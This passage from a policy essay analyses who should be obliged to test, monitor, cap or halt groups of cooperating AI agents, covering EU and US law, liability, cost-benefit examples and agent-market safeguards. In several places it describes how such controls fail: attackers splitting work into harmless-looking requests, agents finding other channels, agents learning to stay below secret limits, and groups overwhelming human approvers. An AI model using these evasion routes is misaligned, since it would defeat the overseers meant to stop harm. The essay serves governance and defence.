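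The developer knows how the model performed in its own tests, including any run with refusals turned off. When customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can also see how many copies each customer runs and what those copies read and write, and it can block an account at once. In this example a cloud company hosts the copies, so the developer may see much less. Close monitoring is also expensive, and a developer that blocks accounts too readily will cut off honest security firms.

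The start-up, as integrator, knows how the agents share work and what tools they have. Before selling the software, it can limit the number of agents or remove the channel they use to communicate. It loses much of this control if customers can download and change the software. Its main cost would be testing. The illustrative test plan described earlier came to $390,000, so repeating it for three new models a year would cost more than $1 million. Many start-ups could not afford that, though a large company easily could.

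The consultancy, as deployer, knows what the agents are working on and which passwords they hold. It can cancel the passwords and end the run, losing little more than the interrupted work. But it probably can't judge how capable the group is, and it may have bought the tool because it lacks that expertise.

The cloud company knows who pays and how much computing they use. If it is also an *inference provider*, a service that hosts and runs models for others, it may be able to read the model's inputs and outputs. Customers who only rent its chips can keep these private. In both cases, the company can switch off the machines. Requiring it to look for dangerous groups would cost money and reduce its customers' privacy, and a group could move to another cloud.

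The marketplace operator can see dealings between agents with different owners, which no single owner sees in full. It can suspend an agent or halt all trading, but it can't monitor arrangements that agents make elsewhere. Its checks would slow honest trade and might drive customers to a rival.

The user, in this case the bank, knows what it asked for and can withdraw the request. A duty on users to avoid dangerous tasks would impose little burden and might prevent some carelessness, but it wouldn't prevent a deliberate attack, because the user would be the attacker.

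### Four principles for choosing

A rule based on *control* puts the duty on whoever can stop the harm. This is the obvious rule for an emergency. But in the example, the consultancy and the cloud company can each stop the group, and each might wait for the other. The law would have to require one of them to act first and make the other the backup.

A rule based on *knowledge* puts the duty on whoever knows of the danger. This works well for reporting, since only someone with evidence of the danger can report it. But the rule would also have to cover what a competent company would have found out. Otherwise, the start-up could avoid the duty by never testing its agents together.

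A third approach gives the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For example, suppose the tool has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $200,000. The consultancy could prevent 30% of that loss for $10,000, and the start-up could prevent 60% for $50,000. The consultancy's measure is cheaper, but the start-up's is worth more after its cost:

consultancy: 0.3 × $200,000 − $10,000 = $50,000

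start-up: 0.6 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $70,000

Now suppose the developer could prevent 70% of the expected loss, or $140,000, with monitoring that costs $150,000. For this tool alone, the monitoring would cost $10,000 more than it saved. If the same monitoring covered ten similar tools, it would cost $15,000 per tool, for a net saving of $125,000 on each. The developer is therefore often the best choice for measures that protect against many groups at once. However, nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, and every company has a reason to say that another could do the job more cheaply.

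Finally, the law could put the duty on whoever benefits. It seems fair for companies that profit from powerful groups of agents to pay for the danger, and this would discourage groups whose profits don't justify that danger. But the company that earns the most from a group may be unable to stop it.

These principles are more useful for assigning particular duties than for finding one responsible party. Whoever controls a group should stop it, and whoever knows that it has crossed a threshold should report it. Testing should go to whoever can do it well at the lowest cost, usually the integrator for an unusual system and the developer for a common arrangement of its own model. Who pays for the tests and compensates victims should depend mainly on who benefits.

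### Whom the law binds now

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the model's *provider*, normally the company that developed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances".

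If a company modifies a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, it becomes a provider when its own training uses more than 2 × 10²⁵. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for models with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. That is a sixth of the limit in the example, so a developer that keeps its training figures secret can cause customers who modify its model to become providers after much less training.

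Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the one-third test as indicative and says the new provider's duties cover only the modification. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the high limit, saying that businesses that make small changes to existing models should not face an undue burden. That is reasonable if small changes in training bring small changes in ability.

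This assumption is a problem for the start-up's case. The start-up does no training, so its share of the original training compute is zero. That would not change if it ran five thousand copies or found an orchestrator that doubled their success rate, because running a model is not training it. The start-up does not become the provider of a model under this test, however dangerous the tool becomes.

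A company that builds another company's model into a system for the EU market has duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the model's developer normally keeps the duties for the model, while the builder takes on those for the system. But the strictest system duties depend mainly on what the system is for. They cover listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and a tool that searches for software flaws is not obviously among them.

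Most of the high-risk rules are also delayed until 2 December 2027 under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Once they apply, a deployer will take on a provider's duties if it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the whole Act is expected to be in effect in 2028.

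Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). So the Commission could act against the developer of the model inside the start-up's tool. But the developer may not know that the tool exists, and restricting the model would affect all the model's other customers.

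California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on companies that train frontier models, so those duties don't apply to the start-up, the consultancy or the bank either. A federal law might follow the same pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to build national rules from state laws, including these two and Illinois's SB 315.

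Product liability, which makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, can apply to a company whether or not it trains models. Goemans and colleagues point out that product liability, general negligence law, data protection, consumer protection and industry-specific rules often already require the provider of a system to manage its risks. The start-up is therefore still subject to other laws, even though the laws on frontier models don't cover it.

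Liability is still a poor substitute for a duty to act when a group crosses a threshold. It usually applies only after someone has been harmed, and the victim may have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This is difficult when a criminal misused a tool that worked as intended, or when investigators can't trace which agents did what. Also, a start-up with $2 million in assets can't pay for $100 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

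### Proposals for spreading the duties

Goemans and colleagues propose three kinds of governance that would extend beyond the developer. In *system governance*, companies whose systems are much more capable than the models inside them would test those systems and add safeguards, as many developers do for models. This would matter most for systems built for coding, AI research or cybersecurity, so it would cover the start-up. The developer would explain what its own tests covered and where they fell short. Finding the few systems that need this attention among many harmless ones would be hard, but developers could help because they often know which customers run hundreds of copies.

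*Agent governance* concerns what people may delegate to agents and how those agents may act. It includes limits on access, rules for communication and ways to identify each agent. These measures could apply even to a group that nobody designed. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. Rules for granting and checking agents' permissions came third in importance. The paper discloses that two of the companies whose staff helped write it sell related services. Permissions work only if the services that agents use enforce them.

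*Cloud governance* would give duties to the companies that supply the computing. They could check who their customers are, or look for signs of misuse in what the models read and write or for unusual patterns of computing. Goemans and colleagues suggest that an automatic monitor could keep and inspect particular records only after a strong sign of misuse. But critics consider identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules. Some customers also rent chips to run their own models, and monitoring them without reading their private data may require new technology.

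False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, ten of whom run dangerous groups. Its detector finds 90% of the dangerous groups and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9 dangerous customers and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. If the company investigated only customers whom a second, independent detector of the same quality also flagged, about 8 dangerous customers and 10 harmless ones would remain.

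Goemans and colleagues likewise expect these methods to work best together, for example when suspicious content coincides with a jump in computing. But at an honest security firm, the same work can produce both signs. The consultancy also searches code for flaws and uses a lot of computing in bursts, so both detectors might flag it. The cloud company would need to know in advance that this was its legitimate business. A dangerous group also might not use enough computing to stand out, and it will become less likely to stand out as ordinary businesses run larger groups of agents.

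Goemans and colleagues don't claim that all of these approaches could be put into practice immediately, and they acknowledge that critics may see them as a wasteful patchwork of rules. They reply that waiting for model-based rules to fail would leave governments unprepared. That argument supports developing and testing the approaches now more strongly than it supports imposing all of them at once on companies that run groups of agents.

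OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, proposes that governments require developers, inference providers, deployers and users "to secure the systems they control". OpenAI cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. Under this principle, OpenAI would have had to contain its agents and Hugging Face would have had to protect its servers. Having both defences is safer, but the victim of an attack should not have to bear the consequences of another company's failure to contain its agents. As a developer, OpenAI also has an interest in rules that share the burden with others, although its proposal covers developers too.

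The principle works less well when the danger arises between systems. The consultancy could secure its computers perfectly and still run a group of agents that attacks somebody else. Preventing such attacks requires a duty to control what the group does as well as a duty to keep intruders out.

Other companies have made different proposals. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compare five companies' positions in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that companies should be obliged to know their cloud, customers and content, and that operators of critical infrastructure should be able to disconnect an AI system that misbehaves. Google would have developers certify significantly more capable models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Pielemeier and colleagues describe the positions as a variety of proposals without clear rules, and call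 for responsibility and liability to be clearly assigned.

A default rule could make responsibility clear. The developer would be responsible for groups built on its model until an integrator registered the system, tested it and showed that it could stop every agent, at which point responsibility would pass to the integrator. Someone would always be responsible, and integrators would have a reason to register if developers refused to serve large unregistered systems. But developers might then refuse small customers to avoid the risk. The rule would also have to require insurance, or a developer could pass its responsibility to a company with no money.

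The alternative is to make every party responsible for the whole harm. A victim could then claim from whichever company was able to pay, and the companies could settle their shares afterwards. This is useful for compensation but less so in an emergency, when several parties may investigate without any of them acting. Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of holding anyone accountable in a large group the "problem of many hands". They point out that company law has a partial solution, because a firm can be liable for what its employees do together. Unlike a firm, though, a group of agents that formed by accident may have no owners, assets or address.

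### What each party could have to do

A trigger obligation for a group could contain six kinds of measure. The table shows who could carry out each one.

| Measure | Who could do it | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest the group | Integrator, or developer for common arrangements | After a new model, a better scaffold or a large increase in agents | Slow and expensive |
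| Notify others | Whoever has evidence | When several parties control different parts | False alarms; may reveal a dangerous method |
| Cap parallel agents | Developer, inference provider or integrator | When each attempt rarely succeeds | Attackers can use several accounts |
| Restrict communication | Integrator or deployer | When defenders can respond within hours | Agents may find another channel |
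| Monitor across accounts | Developer or inference provider | When one attacker uses many accounts | Less privacy; other companies' models are out of view |
| Stop the whole group | Deployer, with developer or cloud company as backup | When harm has begun or is close | May miss some agents |

How much a cap helps depends on how hard the task is. In the earlier example of 200 agents sharing their solutions to five steps, each try had a 10% chance of success and the group finished in about five hours. With a cap of 20 agents, the chance that at least one solves a step in an hour is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so the group needs only about 5.7 hours. If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the same cap lengthens the task from about 28 hours to about 252, or ten and a half days. A defender who needs two days to respond would be too late on the easier task with or without the cap, but on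 the harder task the cap would give them enough time.

To stop a group of agents, an overseer must be able to find all of them. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking every task that an agent starts or passes to others, so that an overseer can halt work spread over many machines. They also propose planning how to restart the work safely after a false alarm. A restart plan makes it easier to order a halt, since staff will hesitate if stopping the agents would destroy a week of legitimate work.

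Notifying others is easy only if people know whom to tell. The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance. They ranked incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness, including plans that deal with the complicated chains of companies behind AI products. In the example, the start-up would tell the developer that an ordinary-looking arrangement had crossed the threshold, and the developer could check whether other customers used something similar. Neither should publish the arrangement until others have had time to respond.

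Different measures should require different degrees of certainty. A credible warning is enough to justify a short pause or a lower cap on the number of agents, because both are easy to reverse. A retest can then show whether the group crossed the threshold and whether it should stay off. If harm is already happening, the deployer should stop the group before investigating.

### Safeguards for markets of agents

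Control is hardest to assign when agents have different owners. Tomašev and colleagues propose that such agents should trade inside a controlled market, where an operator can see and limit what they do. The market would have few connections to the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and someone would monitor each connection. People would have to approve any action with serious effects outside the market. Every agent, including any that other agents helped create, would have an identity tied to its legal owner.

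The market would also have *circuit breakers*, automatic limits like those that stock exchanges use to suspend trading. They could be triggered if transactions between agents rose suddenly or if one group bought an unusually large share of the computing power. The operator might begin by charging more for each transaction or slowing down particular agents, and pause the whole market only if necessary. Normal trading would resume after an investigation.

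Other limits would apply to capability more directly. If a group's success rate on test tasks jumped, or an agent began to create new agents very quickly, the system could isolate the agents involved and restrict their computing power. Barriers between parts of the market would stop an agent that runs programs from freely contacting one that holds sensitive data. Some limits would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

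Owners could also have to deposit a bond before their agents took on risky tasks, and lose it if an agent acted maliciously or negligently. The bond has to be large when misconduct is hard to detect. If an owner keeps the gain from misconduct, g, and loses the bond, S, with probability q, then the bond deters misconduct for an owner who cares only about money when

q × S > g

For a gain of $50,000 and a 20% chance of detection, the bond would have to exceed $250,000. Small firms might not be able to afford this, and a government's hackers might not care about the loss.

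Tomašev and colleagues themselves discuss several weaknesses. Agents are useful because they affect the world outside the market, but every connection to the outside is also a way for harm to escape. A capable group could overwhelm the people who approve its actions. Safer agents may cost more to run and lose business to less careful ones, so the market would have to reward safety. Someone might also take control of the operator and use its powers for their own ends.

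The proposal is most convincing for businesses that already need a shared platform, such as buyers and suppliers whose agents negotiate with one another. The platform's operator could make good conduct a condition of entry, but this wouldn't affect agents that have no reason to join. Many of the safeguards are also still only research ideas.

### Four cases

*A company's internal fleet* is the easiest case because the responsible company is easy to identify. A developer that runs thousands of agents on its own research is also the integrator, deployer and user, and often controls the computing resources. Reid and colleagues use the term *singular governance* when one organisation governs every agent in a system and can act on all of it. But the people who could stop the work may depend on its success, and outsiders may know nothing about it.

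The company therefore has to divide responsibility among its own staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that the Code requires developers to assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and independently checking that this management works. The team that runs a fleet of agents could own the risk, another team could monitor the agents, and a senior manager could oversee both teams. Internal auditors could check the arrangement.

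One of these people must have clear authority to stop the fleet, so that a warning like the one OpenAI's staff received before the attack on Hugging Face leads to action. A company that finds an unplanned group should be able to stop the whole group first, then retest its agents with and without communication, and tell anyone whose systems the agents might have reached.

There are far fewer choices about who must act in a case like that of the state-backed group that built a system around Claude Code in 2025. The attackers were the integrator, deployer and user at once, so a duty on any of these roles would have achieved nothing. Anthropic, the developer, was much better placed to act. It disrupted the campaign and published a report on it, which shows that it could see and stop at least some of what happened.

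For attacks like this, a developer should monitor across accounts, block the whole group instead of one account at a time, and notify the targets and other developers. These measures will sometimes fail because attackers can divide their work into requests that look harmless. Attackers may also move to another company's model after losing access, so notification matters even when the first developer has stopped the group on its own servers.

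*A system that mixes several companies' models* is manageable when a lawful company builds it. That company can see every part, test the parts together and stop the system, so it should have the main duty to act. Freshfields explains that under European law, when several organisations develop one model together, the provider is usually their coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself. That rule doesn't cover a start-up that buys access to two finished models, but it suggests that whoever coordinates the parts should be responsible for the whole system.

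If the integrator is a criminal, each developer sees only its own part. If an attack needs two models, and each developer has an independent 30% chance of noticing and blocking its part, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Blocking a model helps only if the attacker can't replace it. The developers would do better if they could compare suspicious accounts, but they are rivals and their customers expect privacy. A cloud company that hosts both models might see the whole system without the developers sharing data, and would then be a better choice for monitoring than either of them.

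*A system built entirely on open weights* may have no developer that can see or stop it. If a lawful company builds it, the integrator can still test it and limit the number of agents. If criminals run it on rented chips, the cloud company may notice who they are or how they use the chips, and can switch off the machines. If they run it on their own hardware, the criminals are the only one of the six parties that can stop the group.

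The developer of an open-weight model has to act before release, because it can't withdraw the weights if somebody later finds a better scaffold. It can test large groups, allow a wider safety margin and delay publication if a group crosses a threshold. A strict rule would seriously hinder researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and it would achieve little if an equally capable model were already available. Basing the rule on the most capable group that the developer could reasonably foresee seems fairer than making the developer responsible for every later use.

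### Groups that nobody is well placed to stop

Even agents with honest owners can form a group that nobody controls. Suppose a thousand companies each run one agent on the same public message board, and the agents begin to share ways around security checks. Each company can stop its own agent, but the other 999 continue. The board's owner could close it, but the agents could move to another. Perhaps no company has enough information to recognise that the group has crossed a threshold, let alone permission to test the group.

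Reid and colleagues call such settings *open environments*, where agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority. Their report identifies problems that neither individual organisations nor voluntary alliances can solve, but it does not recommend policies. At least two public functions seem to be missing in this example. Someone would need to collect warnings from many companies and recognise that they concerned one group, and someone would need legal authority to ask all the owners to stop their agents at once. A government agency could do both, although its power would need limits and owners would need a way to challenge mistakes.

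An agency could not switch off a private group of open-weight agents, either. For that case, Goemans and colleagues propose *societal resilience*, meaning measures that reduce the damage an attack can do or help people recover from it. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences without knowing whether a person, a single model or a thousand agents designed them. Similarly, defenders can prevent cyberattacks by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI's blueprint describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders may have an advantage because the strongest offensive abilities are not yet widely available.
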